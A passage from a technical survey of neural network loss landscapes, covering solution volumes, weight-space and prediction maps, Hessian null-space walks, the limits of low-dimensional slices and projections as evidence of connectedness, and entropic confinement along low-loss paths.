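2. Accept the change with probability g(old level)/g(new level), or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply g at the current level by a factor f greater than 1, which makes further visits to that level less likely.
4. When the walk has visited all levels about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue.

If g were exact, the walk would spend equal time at every level, so it would visit rare solutions as often as common failures.

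Mele and colleagues found that the structure of the data has a large effect on the counts, so the volume of solutions depends on the task as well as the network. For a perceptron with random inputs and labels from another perceptron, the counts follow a bell curve centred on 50% errors. For 60 examples in two well-separated clusters on opposite sides of the origin, a perceptron with 41 weights most often got either every example right or every example wrong. Solutions were therefore common at about 1.5 examples per weight, well above the 0.833 at which binary weights can no longer fit random labels.

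The number of connected components cannot be worked out from these counts, because the walk can go from one solution to another through networks that make errors. The algorithm adds up the solutions at each level without recording whether an error-free path joins them.

Two earlier groups of experiments had given conflicting results on the volume hypothesis. Peleg and Hein found that typical solutions generalised worse than trained ones, while Yang and colleagues found the opposite using larger training sets. Yang and colleagues' *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025) treats each weight as a particle on a line and estimates volumes for networks with up to a million weights. The 2026 journal version reports that the solutions with the most volume generally outperform those found by SGD, especially in narrower networks. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability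 in a neural network* (2022) had similarly found that, for a small network classifying points arranged in spirals, most of the volume at zero training error had high test accuracy.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that the amount of data explains the conflict. They used Wang-Landau sampling to estimate the volume of binary-weight networks at each combination of training and test accuracy, with 30, 300 and 600 training examples. For a convolutional network with about 76,000 weights, the table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that have zero training error with the average test accuracy from full-batch gradient descent.

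| Data | Training examples | Typical solution | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap shrinks as the training set grows, which fits both earlier results. More of the solution volume also concentrates around a single test accuracy. But the gap was still 9 to 14 points at 600 examples, and for a deeper network on MNIST it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. The proposed resolution is plausible, but it depends on the trend continuing in larger datasets and in networks with continuous weights.

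The effects of width and depth on generalisation are unsettled. Peleg and Hein found that extra width left the test accuracy of guess and check mostly unchanged, while extra depth reduced it. Pakman and colleagues found that typical solutions in wider networks were usually slightly more accurate, and that depth had mixed effects. For matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess and check generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

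### Does the start determine the component?

In the smallest two-neuron network, the starting point can determine which component training reaches. When a neuron's incoming weight is zero, the neuron responds to neither input and its gradient is zero. So if training moves in small enough steps, no incoming weight can change sign. A network that starts with w₁ positive and w₂ negative either reaches the component with those signs or fails to solve the task. Larger steps could move weights past zero and let the network reach the other component.

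This happens even though the solutions fill 1/8 of weight space, a very large fraction. The solutions of the perceptron with 100 perpendicular inputs fill only 2^(−100) of weight space, but they form one component, so every successful run ends there. Whether the initialisation matters therefore depends on the shape of the solution set and on how training moves through weight space, and the volume fraction does not determine either.

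Frankle and colleagues found that, in larger networks, even copies with identical starting weights can end up with a high loss barrier on the straight line between them. But the layer-by-layer path searches joined networks with independent starting weights. Each joined pair therefore lies in the same component at the loss threshold of its path, despite the different starting weights.

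## What do low-dimensional maps of trained weights show?

Researchers compare hundreds or thousands of trained networks at once by plotting each network's weights as a point on a two-dimensional map. On some maps every training run forms its own cluster, while on others nearly all the runs coincide. The difference depends mostly on which networks the researchers sampled and how they measured the distance between them.

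### Four ways to draw a map

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two directions gives the flat projection that keeps the most variance, but it removes any differences along the other directions.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) takes a table of distances between pairs of points and places the points on a map so that the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. It doesn't need the points' original coordinates, so it works with any measure of how much two networks differ. If the table contains straight-line distances, classical MDS gives the same picture as PCA.

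Two other methods, t-SNE and UMAP, aim to keep neighbours together. For each point, t-SNE converts the distances to the other points into probabilities of choosing each one as a neighbour, then arranges the map to reproduce those probabilities. UMAP links each point to a set number of nearest neighbours and places linked points close together. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* that these methods roughly preserve short distances but distort the overall geometry. The distance between two clusters on such a map is therefore a poor measure of their distance in weight space.

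Every flat map distorts a large set of points that are all equally far apart. Three such points form a triangle on a page, but a fourth needs a third dimension, and 1,000 points need 999 dimensions. The first two PCA directions of those 1,000 points contain only 2/999 of the variance, or about 0.2%.

Separately trained networks come close to this case, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If the networks' weight vectors all have length r, almost every pair is nearly √2·r apart.

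### Maps of training runs

Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, trained convolutional networks with 819,557 weights on MNIST and saved the weights along the way. The solutions were all about equally far from each other and from the origin. This was true of five networks with different random starts, five that shared a start but received the data in different orders, and five copies of a network that had already trained for ten passes through the data. Lipton takes the equal distances as a sign of strong symmetry in weight space, but independent changes in so many dimensions are enough to explain them.

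Lipton also applied PCA to a single run of 200 passes. Two components explained 81.39% of the variance and ten explained 95.63%. A long random walk in a high-dimensional space gives similar figures, so they do not establish that training is almost confined to a plane. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed in 2018 that the k-th component of such a walk explains a fraction 6/(π²k²) of its variance, or 76% for the first two components together and 94% for the first ten. The percentages also describe only the path of one run, not the set of solutions.

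Lipton reads the results as evidence of many low-error basins, each containing a large flat region. The networks reached zero error by the hundredth pass and their weights kept moving for the next hundred, which is good evidence for flat regions. The evidence for separate basins is weaker, because Lipton sampled only training runs and did not look for low-loss paths between them.

In *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress*, Schürholt and Borth (2020) trained two tiny MNIST networks, with 2,160 and 1,376 weights, 250 times each, changing only the random seed. They saved a checkpoint of the weights after every epoch and grouped the checkpoints by repeatedly merging the two clusters whose nearest members were closest. When 250 clusters remained, each contained the checkpoints of exactly one run, and the distances between clusters were almost constant.

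The clusters remained after compression to 50 dimensions but not to five. In five dimensions, on average only 84% of the checkpoints in a cluster came from its main run for one architecture, and 47% for the other. The UMAP plots show the runs as separate strings. This was almost inevitable, because Schürholt and Borth set UMAP to use three neighbours per point, and a checkpoint's nearest neighbours are nearly always from its own run. They conclude that each run stays near its starting point and that even 250 runs sample weight space very sparsely. They do not claim to show whether low-loss paths join the runs.

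Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *The Distance Between the Weights of the Neural Network Is Meaningful*, used multidimensional scaling (MDS) to map 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks before and after training, and both times the points were spread evenly over a sphere. They infer that every set of weights that training can reach is equally likely to appear. But MDS would produce the same picture for any large set of equally distant points, because an evenly covered sphere is the three-dimensional layout that best fits those distances.

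In a second experiment, the same team trained 200 networks from two sets of starting weights, 100 from each. On the map, the trained networks lay near their starting points and so formed two groups. Because the experimenters chose the number of starting points, the number of groups does not show how many regions the solution set has.

Other studies varied many settings besides the random seed. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 3,000 convolutional networks with one architecture but different optimisers, activation functions, initialisations and other settings. They saved 20 snapshots of each run, which gave 60,000 points. To keep the computation manageable, they used each network's 16,880 convolutional weights and left out the 75,988 in its fully connected layers. They then reduced the data to ten dimensions with PCA and to two with UMAP.

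The map has clear groups by optimiser, activation function and initialisation. Most of the untrained networks are in one corner, and some small clusters away from the main body consist of runs that got stuck. Eilertsen and colleagues describe the main body as a manifold, but they use the map to find traces of the training settings, not to count regions of low loss. The map could not be used to count them, because the networks cover five datasets and four activation functions. Networks that solve different tasks, or that compute different functions from the same weights, do not share a solution set. Some of the grouping also follows directly from the settings. For example, one initialisation sets every weight to 0.1, while another draws the weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

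Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, found that networks can also group by training data. Volunteers' home computers trained thousands of small recurrent networks, each to imitate one of five simple machines. On a UMAP map of the weights, the networks grouped by the machine they imitated. Clemens also trained networks on versions of the machines with a "backdoor", a three-command sequence that inverts the next three outputs. For four of the five machines, these networks formed groups separate from the ordinary ones. Here too, each group has its own task and therefore its own solution set.

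In *Low-Loss Space in Neural Networks is Continuous and Fully Connected*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) used PCA on each layer to plot networks from the paths they had built between separately trained LeNet5 networks. They attribute the older idea that minima are isolated points to low-dimensional pictures. They conclude that the low-loss space is one connected region, based on the loss they measured along the paths and not on the plots, since a PCA plot of a path looks continuous whether the loss along it is high or low.

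### Walking along flat directions

All these maps show places that training reaches. Huang and colleagues instead start from a trained network, which they call the anchor, and move its weights while keeping its outputs nearly the same. Their method, Hessian Null Space Continuation, measures how far the outputs have drifted from those of the anchor θ₀:

L(θ) = ½ × average over inputs x of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖²

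This function-matching loss is zero at the anchor and can never be negative, so its slope there is zero as well. For a small change δ in the weights, it is therefore approximately

½ δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The directions with eigenvalues close to zero form an approximate null space, in which a small step barely affects the outputs.

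A walk repeats three operations:

1. **Step.** Move the weights a short distance within the null space.
2. **Restore.** Take several gradient-descent steps on the function-matching loss to correct the drift.
3. **Check.** Accept the new weights if the loss is below a ceiling. Otherwise undo the step, shorten the next one and recompute the null space.

The null space must also be updated regularly during a successful walk, because the flat directions change as the weights move. For example, a network that computes f(x) = abx, with the single input x = 1, has output ab, so the flat direction at the anchor a = b = 1 is (1, −1). A step to (1.1, 0.9) lowers the product to 0.99. Restoring the product to 1 brings the weights to about (1.104, 0.905), where the flat direction is about (1.104, −0.905).

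Repeated small steps can follow one branch of the curve ab = 1 a long way. They never reach the other branch, where a and b are both negative, even though every point on it gives the same output. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method searches locally and does not show whether other regions exist.

Their main experiments use the three-bit memory networks described earlier, which have 4,611 weights. A direction counts as flat if its eigenvalue is below a thousandth of the largest, which makes about 4,418 of the 4,611 directions flat. Each undirected walk follows one random direction, projected onto the current null space. Each step includes 12 restoring steps, and the ceiling applies to the task loss.

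Huang and colleagues can also steer a walk to increase some chosen quantity. They compute its gradient and multiply the component along each eigenvector by

1 / (1 + λ/μ)

where λ is the eigenvalue and μ sets the cut-off. A component with λ far below μ passes almost unchanged, one with λ = μ is halved, and one with λ = 99μ keeps 1% of its size. They used this to drive networks away from the anchor's internal workings, as measured by two scores. One, CKA, compares the pattern of similarities among a network's internal activities. The other, DSA, compares how those activities change over time.

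A simpler approach would be to train a network with a penalty for resembling the anchor. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the loss exceeded the ceiling within the first 20 steps and came down later. This method can find a different solution, but it doesn't show whether a low-loss path connects that solution to the anchor. A null-space walk produces a sequence of low-loss networks starting at the anchor, although, as with other path searches, the loss between consecutive points needs a separate check.

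The walks cover only part of the low-loss set because they preserve the anchor's outputs, not just its performance. Huang and colleagues chose this restriction because training stops with a small gradient in the task loss, so the loss can increase even along a direction without curvature. In a test designed to expose this problem, the task loss rose about tenfold over 300 steps when they followed its flat directions, but stayed within 10% of its starting value when they used the function-matching loss instead.

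### One set of networks, two maps

Huang and colleagues trained ten anchors and ran nine walks from each, three undirected and three for each kind of steering. From five of the anchors, they also ran walks that steered away from the endpoint of an earlier walk. They took four checkpoints from each walk and added 40 separately trained networks, for a total of 470 networks. They drew one MDS map from the distances between the networks' weights and another from the differences between their internal representations, measured as 1 − CKA.

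On the weight map, each of the ten anchors is at the centre of its own cluster, surrounded by the networks from its walks. Every walk stays closer to its own anchor than to any other. On the representation map, all ten anchors and the 40 other trained networks lie at nearly the same point. The steered walks move away from that point in many directions, reaching several times the distance between separately trained networks.

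An earlier map of 131 networks, based on a single anchor, showed a similar mismatch. The steered walks stayed closer to the anchor in weights than the undirected walks or ten separately trained networks did, but moved much further from it in representation than either group. Every network on that map was more than 99.9% accurate on the task.

A reader might count ten regions on the weight map but only one on the representation map. Huang and colleagues treat the networks from each walk as part of a connected low-loss region around that walk's anchor, but they do not claim that the ten regions are separate. The clusters result largely from the design, because each walk starts at its own anchor and nothing steers it towards another, so they need not be separate connected components. Steering a walk from one trained network towards another would test connectedness more directly, and Huang and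 colleagues leave this to future work.

The closeness of the networks on the representation map is not evidence that the solutions form one connected set either. CKA compares activations without regard to which neuron produces them, so the CKA distance between a network and a copy with its neurons reordered is zero even if no path of solutions connects them.

Huang and colleagues also mapped 20 walks from a vision transformer with 22 million weights, trained to classify ImageNet images. They steered half the walks by CKA and half by a score that compares which images the network treats as nearest neighbours. The two kinds of walk left the starting network in different directions in all three maps, which were based on the weights, CKA and the nearest-neighbour score. But the walks steered by nearest neighbours formed a tight cluster near the starting network in the CKA map and spread widely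 in the other two, so how scattered the same networks look can depend on the measure used to make the map. Because all the walks began at one network, these maps don't show whether networks from separate training runs are connected.

The Hessian also gives a rough measure of how constrained a network is. In convolutional networks for subsets of CIFAR-100, the share of flat directions grew with width and shrank as the number of classes increased. Adding classes also made the outputs more sensitive to steps along the directions the walks followed. Huang and colleagues suggest that these effects of adding classes might explain why harder tasks seem to split the landscape into separate basins. Their measurements are consistent with that explanation but do not test it, because they cover only the landscape around individual networks.

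### Maps of predictions

A map can also leave the weights out altogether and compare only what the networks predict. Mao and colleagues describe a classifier by the probabilities it assigns to every class for every image. If two networks give class c the probabilities p(c) and q(c) on an image, the Bhattacharyya distance between them on that image is

−ln Σ_c √(p(c)q(c))

and the distance between the networks is the average over all images. Identical predictions have distance zero. The distance from a network to perfect predictions is half its cross-entropy loss, so it is about 1.15 for a network that gives all ten CIFAR-10 classes equal probability.

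Mao and colleagues trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10. They varied the architecture, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, weight decay, image distortions and random seed, and saved each run about 70 times. This gave 151,407 sets of predictions, each a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. They mapped the points with a variant of MDS called InPCA. By their measure, three dimensions preserve 76% of the structure in the distances between points, and 50 dimensions preserve 98%.

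The map appears to show nearly all the training runs following one low-dimensional manifold from uninformed to accurate predictions. Architecture affects a run's route most, followed by the optimisation method, while the random starting weights matter little. Larger networks follow much the same route as smaller ones of similar design but advance further with each update. Even networks first trained on random labels soon joined the others' route when training switched to the correct labels.

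Some of this agreement is unavoidable. If two networks both give the correct class a probability of at least 99% on every training image, the distance between their predictions is at most about 0.01, so successful runs must end close together. The similarity of their paths during training and their behaviour on new images are more informative. On test data, three dimensions still preserve 63% of the structure, but the runs of different architectures are easier to tell apart and end at different distances from perfect predictions.

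Distances on these maps can also be misleading. In InPCA, some axes add to the squared distance between two points and others subtract from it. Well-trained networks can therefore appear far from the point that represents perfect predictions even though the actual distance is small.

Maps of predictions can look quite different depending on the method. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, in *Deep Ensembles* (2019), used t-SNE to map the predictions of networks during training, and runs from different random starts appeared in separate regions. This is compatible with the InPCA map, because InPCA emphasises the large change from untrained to trained networks, which all runs share, while t-SNE emphasises each checkpoint's nearest neighbours, which tend to come from the same run.

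The single manifold that Mao and colleagues found describes the networks' predictions, and it does not imply that the networks are connected in weight space. Their networks have between about 300,000 and 44 million weights, so many of them do not share a weight space. Within one architecture, a map of predictions puts every reordering of a network's neurons at the same point. For example, the solutions for the smallest two-neuron network from earlier form two components that are reordered copies of each other, and these would coincide on the map.

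## What can a two-dimensional picture prove about connectedness?

A picture can prove that a solution set is disconnected if it shows the whole set, each network's position in it depends continuously on the weights, and the image is in separate pieces. If a path of solutions joins two networks, plotting every network on the path gives an unbroken curve. A connected set therefore has a connected image, so an image in two pieces must come from a set with at least two components.

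An unbroken two-dimensional picture doesn't prove that the solutions form one connected set, because solutions from different connected components can land on the same point. A gap between sampled networks doesn't prove that the set is disconnected either. All the weight maps in the previous section show only samples, so an empty area may be full of solutions that no training run reached.

### Choosing the axes

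Whether a two-dimensional plot reveals that a solution set is disconnected can depend on the axes. In the smallest two-neuron network, the solutions are the points where both outgoing weights, a₁ and a₂, are positive and the incoming weights, w₁ and w₂, have opposite signs. If we plot the solutions by their outgoing weights, both components fill the same upper right quarter of the plane. If we plot them by their incoming weights, one component fills the lower right quarter and the other fills the upper left. These quarters could touch only at the origin, which is not a solution, so this plot proves that the set is disconnected.

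Even with good axes, the gap can be too thin to see. In a plot of w₁ against a₁, the components fill the left and right halves of the region where a₁ is positive, with only the line w₁ = 0 between them, so thousands of randomly drawn solutions would look like one continuous cloud. With badly chosen axes, there is no gap. If we project the four-dimensional weight space onto a random plane, the images of the two components overlap with probability 1, because separating them requires a direction in the plane along which position doesn't depend on either outgoing weight.

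Proofs of disconnection avoid this problem by deriving a coordinate along which the solution set has a gap. Nguyen's argument for narrow networks, for example, amounts to plotting the solutions on a single axis, the determinant of a matrix of neuron outputs. The plot has a gap at zero, with solutions on both sides.

### Slices and islands

A slice shows only the networks on one chosen line or plane. It can prove that two solutions are connected but not that they are disconnected, which is the reverse of a projection. If they lie in the same unbroken region of the slice, a path within the slice joins them, so they belong to the same component. Solutions in separate regions may still be connected by a path that leaves the slice and comes back. For example, a ring is connected, but a straight line through its centre crosses it in two separate places.

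| Picture | Unbroken region | Separate regions |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of the whole set | Proves nothing | Prove that the set is disconnected |
| Projection of a sample | Proves nothing | Prove nothing |
| Slice | Proves that the points in it are connected | Prove nothing |

A slice can look exactly like a projection. The three-neuron network has a connected solution set, but if we fix all its outgoing weights at 1 and w₃ at 0, then plot the solutions by w₁ and w₂, they fill only the upper left and lower right quarters of the plane. The two-neuron network's solutions fill the same quarters when projected onto its incoming weights. In the three-neuron plot, the gap appears only because of where we took the slice. If we fix w₃ at 0.01 instead, the third neuron covers the input 1, and the solutions form one piece that fills everything except the upper right quarter.

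The choice of plane matters in practical networks too. In *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Fort and Jastrzebski (2019) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and plotted the test loss on planes through the solutions. One plane through two solutions showed a region of high loss separating them. Another plane through the same two solutions, and through a point they had optimised midway between them, showed a low-loss path connecting them.

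### Random slices through one solution

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, draw slices centred on a single trained network θ\*. They plot

L(θ\* + αδ + βη)

where α and β are the coordinates on the plot and δ and η are random directions in weight space. Because of the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, a network with small weights can look much sharper than an equivalent one with large weights. To correct for this, they scale each filter in a random direction (the weights leading into one neuron or feature map) to the length of the corresponding filter in θ\*. Li and colleagues use these "filter-normalised" plots to compare the sharpness of solutions and the effects of depth and skip connections.

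A plot of the loss along two random directions typically shows a pit around the solution, whether the solution is an isolated minimum or part of an enormous connected valley. Suppose a network has a million weights and the loss is level in 99% of the dimensions around a solution. A random step of length 1 still has a component of about 0.1 along the 10,000 steep dimensions, and this component varies by less than 1% from one random direction to the next. The loss therefore rises by a similar amount in each random direction, unless a few of the steep dimensions are much steeper than the rest. Fort and Jastrzebski demonstrated the effect in a toy landscape whose low-loss set is made of flat, high-dimensional pieces that all meet at the origin. The set is connected by construction, but a plot along random directions from any point in it looks like a circular well.

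Random two-dimensional slices can miss directions in which the loss falls. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, built a test function with a saddle point, where the loss rises in 1,000 directions and falls in somewhat fewer. Only about 0.5% of 10,000 random slices showed the saddle. In a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10, random slices showed a minimum, but following the direction of strongest downward curvature reduced the training loss to less than a tenth of its value at the centre of the slices.

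Li and colleagues had warned that a bowl-shaped slice does not imply a bowl-shaped landscape. They checked for hidden downward curvature and found that in bowl-shaped regions it was very small compared with the upward curvature, less than 1% as large for their DenseNet. This supports their conclusion that these regions are nearly convex, but it is less informative about connectedness, because a path needs only one direction in which the loss does not rise. Böttcher and Wheeler also dispute the formula that Li and colleagues give for curvature in a slice. Under either account, downward curvature in a slice means that the full landscape also curves downward in some direction, but a slice without it is weak evidence that the landscape has none.

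### Slices that show any picture

A researcher who can choose the plane freely can make a slice show almost anything. Skorokhodov and Burtsev (2019), in *Loss Landscape Sightseeing with Multi-Point Optimization*, searched for planes on which the loss forms a picture chosen in advance. They defined each plane by a starting point and two directions, and assigned each pixel of a 50 × 50 picture to a point on it. They then trained the starting point and directions together to make the loss low at the black pixels and high at the white ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, and on CIFAR-10, they found every picture of reasonable size that they tried.

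Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Neural Network's Loss Surface Contains Every Low-dimensional Pattern*, proved that for any dataset and any smooth low-dimensional pattern, a large enough network has a slice of its loss surface that shows that pattern. Their construction sets the incoming weights of a few first-layer neurons to zero, so the outputs of those neurons depend only on their biases. These biases become the coordinates of the slice, and the later layers turn them into the chosen pattern. A more elaborate version also puts a nearly optimal solution inside the pattern.

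Nguyen's theorem for wide networks can apply to the same network, since it sets no upper limit on width. When it does, the low-loss set is connected at every threshold, even though on some planes it appears as two or even a hundred separate regions.

### Smooth curves and false clusters in PCA

PCA is a true projection, but in high dimensions it can produce striking shapes from data with no structure. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a long random walk with no landscape to guide it. They proved that its position along the k-th principal axis is proportional to

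(1/k) cos(πks)

where s goes from 0 at the start of the walk to 1 at the end. The first two coordinates are therefore x = cos(πs) and y = ½cos(2πs), up to a common scale. Since y = x² − ½, the map shows a smooth parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely, and so did the middle part of a ResNet-50's training on ImageNet.

A smooth curve on a PCA plot is not evidence that training followed a smooth valley, and neither is a high percentage of explained variance. Li and colleagues report that two axes capture between 40% and 90% of the variation along their training paths, and describe the paths as very low-dimensional. But two axes also capture 76% of the variation in a pure random walk, which is within that range.

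PCA and other maps can also show several clusters when there is only one region. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein consider a random walk in a round bowl, where each step reduces the distance to the bottom by a fraction α and then adds a random vector of length about 1. In high dimensions the walk does not settle at the bottom but wanders over a sphere of radius

1/√(α(2 − α))

which is about 22 for α = 0.001. Two independent walks end up in nearly perpendicular directions, about 32 apart, while any two checkpoints from the last 100 steps of one walk are typically no more than 10 apart. A map of such checkpoints would show one cluster per run, even though the low-loss set is a solid ball.

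### t-SNE and UMAP

The projection rule does not apply to t-SNE and UMAP, because a network's place on their maps depends on the rest of the sample as well as on its own weights. Earlier theorems show that t-SNE preserves round clusters that are far enough apart, but *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that clusters on the map do not imply equally strong clusters in the data.

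Their argument starts from the probability with which t-SNE makes point j a neighbour of point i. This probability is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the points and σ is a scale chosen for point i. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies all of point i's terms by exp(−C/2σ²). This factor cancels when we divide by the sum of the terms, so the map stays the same.

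For example, suppose the squared distances are 1 within each of two clusters and 100 between them. Adding 10,000 to each gives 10,001 and 10,100. The distances now differ by only 0.5%, but t-SNE can still show the same two clusters. More generally, any picture t-SNE can converge to can come from points that are almost equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the distances in various ways by about 1% or less, and got completely different pictures. UMAP was just as unstable on the same data. Maps of separately trained networks could have the same problem because those networks are almost equidistant.

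A two-dimensional picture can also hide clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions in 2,000 dimensions. The centres were far enough apart for t-SNE to show two clusters. Adding one point at the mean of the others destroyed this pattern, because the new point was the nearest neighbour of most of the rest. A map of trained networks could fail in the same way if it included their average or a starting point they share. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point, but several could change the shapes of its clusters.

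In *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, Draganov and Dohn (2024) give further examples for UMAP. The map of a flat sheet hardly changed when they added a line of points at right angles to it. The map of a rolled-up sheet changed considerably when they added 10 or 20 points on the sheet itself.

### Topological tools

Persistent homology estimates the shape of a set from samples in the full space, without projecting them to two dimensions. To count components, it places a ball of radius r around every sample, increases r, and counts the clumps of overlapping balls. Clumps that stay separate over a wide range of r suggest separate components. Counting components this way is equivalent to the clustering that Schürholt and Borth applied to their checkpoints, so it would only separate the same 250 training runs again.

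A reliable count also requires enough samples for the balls to cover the set. Covering a k-dimensional ball with balls of half its radius takes at least 2^k balls, because each has 1/2^k of the volume. This means about a million balls in 20 dimensions and 10³⁰ in 100. By this measure, the 60,000 snapshots that Eilertsen and colleagues collected could cover a ball of at most 15 dimensions, but Huang and colleagues found thousands of flat directions around even a very small network.

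No number of samples is enough for the two-neuron network, because its components come arbitrarily close together. When both outgoing weights are 1,000, the incoming weights (0.001, −0.001) and (−0.001, 0.001) give two solutions with outputs of exactly 1. These solutions lie in different components but are less than 0.003 apart. Scaling every neuron's incoming weight to length 1 before measuring distances, as Pittorino and colleagues do, removes this particular problem.

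Another topological tool, Mapper, summarises a cloud of points as a graph. It divides the range of a chosen quantity, called the filter, into overlapping intervals, clusters the points in each interval, and links clusters that share points. *Topology of Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Gabella, 2019) used Mapper to follow the incoming weights of individual neurons as small networks trained on MNIST. The weights of one layer formed a branching tree when the filter was distance from the origin, and a dense grid, like a surface, when it was the first three PCA coordinates. With any filter, a link between two clusters shows only that they share a point, not that a low-loss path joins them.

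### Two controls that differ by one neuron

Some artefacts are easy to detect. Bergam and colleagues altered a copy of a single-cell dataset so that the distances between points were nearly equal. The t-SNE maps of the two datasets were almost indistinguishable, but their tables of distances in the full space were clearly different. Redrawing a map with several random seeds and settings can also expose patterns that depend on those choices. But neither check tests connectedness. The walks in a round bowl could pass both, because their samples do form clusters.

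A stronger check is to apply the same method to sets whose connectedness is already known. Nguyen's two theorems provide two such sets. The networks have one hidden layer of Leaky ReLU neurons and no output biases, and they are trained on ten MNIST images, one of each digit. The targets are 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. With ten hidden neurons, the set of exact solutions is disconnected, and with eleven it is connected. The disconnection at width 10 also holds for approximate fits, because on any path between solutions with determinants of opposite sign, the squared errors, summed over all 100 outputs, must reach at least 1.

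PCA cannot reveal this disconnection. Swapping two neurons turns a solution with a positive determinant into one with a negative determinant, and standard training is equally likely to find either. The reorderings that preserve the sign can move any pair of neurons to any pair of positions, so the two groups of trained networks have the same average weights and covariances. In any flat projection of a large sample, the two groups therefore form clouds with the same centre and spread.

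Matching the neurons before drawing a map removes clusters caused only by neuron order, but it can also hide real disconnection. At width 10, reordering a network's neurons by an odd number of swaps moves the network to the other side of the gap.

An explicit path search tests connectedness more directly. Fort and Jastrzebski mark several points along the straight line between two solutions, train each one while letting it move only at right angles to the line, and join the results. The controls can show how reliable such a search is. At width 10, it should never join networks with determinants of opposite sign while keeping the summed squared error below 1. At width 11, a path always exists, so any failure means the search missed it.

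## Are connected solutions still separate in practice?

A network trained by SGD usually settles near one solution and stays there, even if path searches can find low-loss paths from it to many others. Solutions on the same path can also differ in mechanism, meaning that they use different internal computations to give the training examples the same labels.

### A level floor with steeper walls

A low-loss path resembles the floor of a valley. If the floor is level but the walls get steeper towards the middle, noise pushes a network back towards the ends. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, call this effect entropic confinement. They illustrate it with a loss that depends on two weights, x across the valley and y along it:

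V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

The loss is zero everywhere on the floor, where x = 0, and g(y) is the curvature of the walls at position y. The random choice of training batches keeps moving x off the floor. If this noise has strength T, the average of x² settles at T/g(y). Off the floor, the loss also has a slope along the valley, ½ g′(y)x², so the average force along the valley is

−(T/2) · g′(y)/g(y)

A loss of (T/2) ln g(y) would produce the same force. Di Carlo and colleagues give T ln g(y), but averaging the slope adds a factor of ½. The force points towards lower curvature and disappears without noise. In SGD, T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

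With one steep direction, the long-run time spent at y is proportional to 1/√g(y), so doubling the curvature reduces it by only 29%. But if the curvature doubles in 100 steep directions at once, the time falls by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. The narrow passages trapped the sampler in the network with 50 hidden neurons for the same reason.

To look for this effect in larger networks, Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and joined them with AutoNEB. The loss on the paths was often slightly lower than at the endpoints, but the curvature, measured by both the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and the sum of its eigenvalues, rose sharply towards the middle. Beyond the second pivot, the loss stayed about constant while the curvature kept rising, so the drop in loss does not explain the increase.

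They then placed networks partway along one path and continued training with SGD, using a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.02. After every 15 updates, they moved each network back to the nearest point on the path. The networks drifted back to the nearer endpoint, even where this raised the loss. Smaller batches and larger learning rates sped up the return, as the formula predicts. However, the formula predicts that the return time is proportional to the batch size, while the measured time grew roughly exponentially with it. Adam and SGD with momentum responded more strongly to the curvature than plain SGD did.

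When Di Carlo and colleagues stopped returning the networks to the path, SGD moved them off it in other directions. The experiment therefore measures the force along one chosen path but does not show where an unconstrained network would go. A flatter path between the same endpoints might also exist, because AutoNEB minimises loss, not curvature.

Di Carlo and colleagues write that curvature breaks the valley into "effectively disconnected" regions, though they note that crossing between them is possible but extremely unlikely. The endpoints are still in one component of the low-loss set. Di Carlo and colleagues also suggest that the same effect may keep SGD away from solutions that generalise badly, but leave this for future work.

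Their model assumes equally strong noise in every direction. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), SGD noise is stronger along steeper directions, which makes it better at selecting flat solutions. In the two-weight model, if the noise across the valley has strength T·g(y), the average of x² is T everywhere and the force becomes −(T/2)g′(y). The force then depends on how quickly the curvature changes along the valley, regardless of how steep the walls already are.

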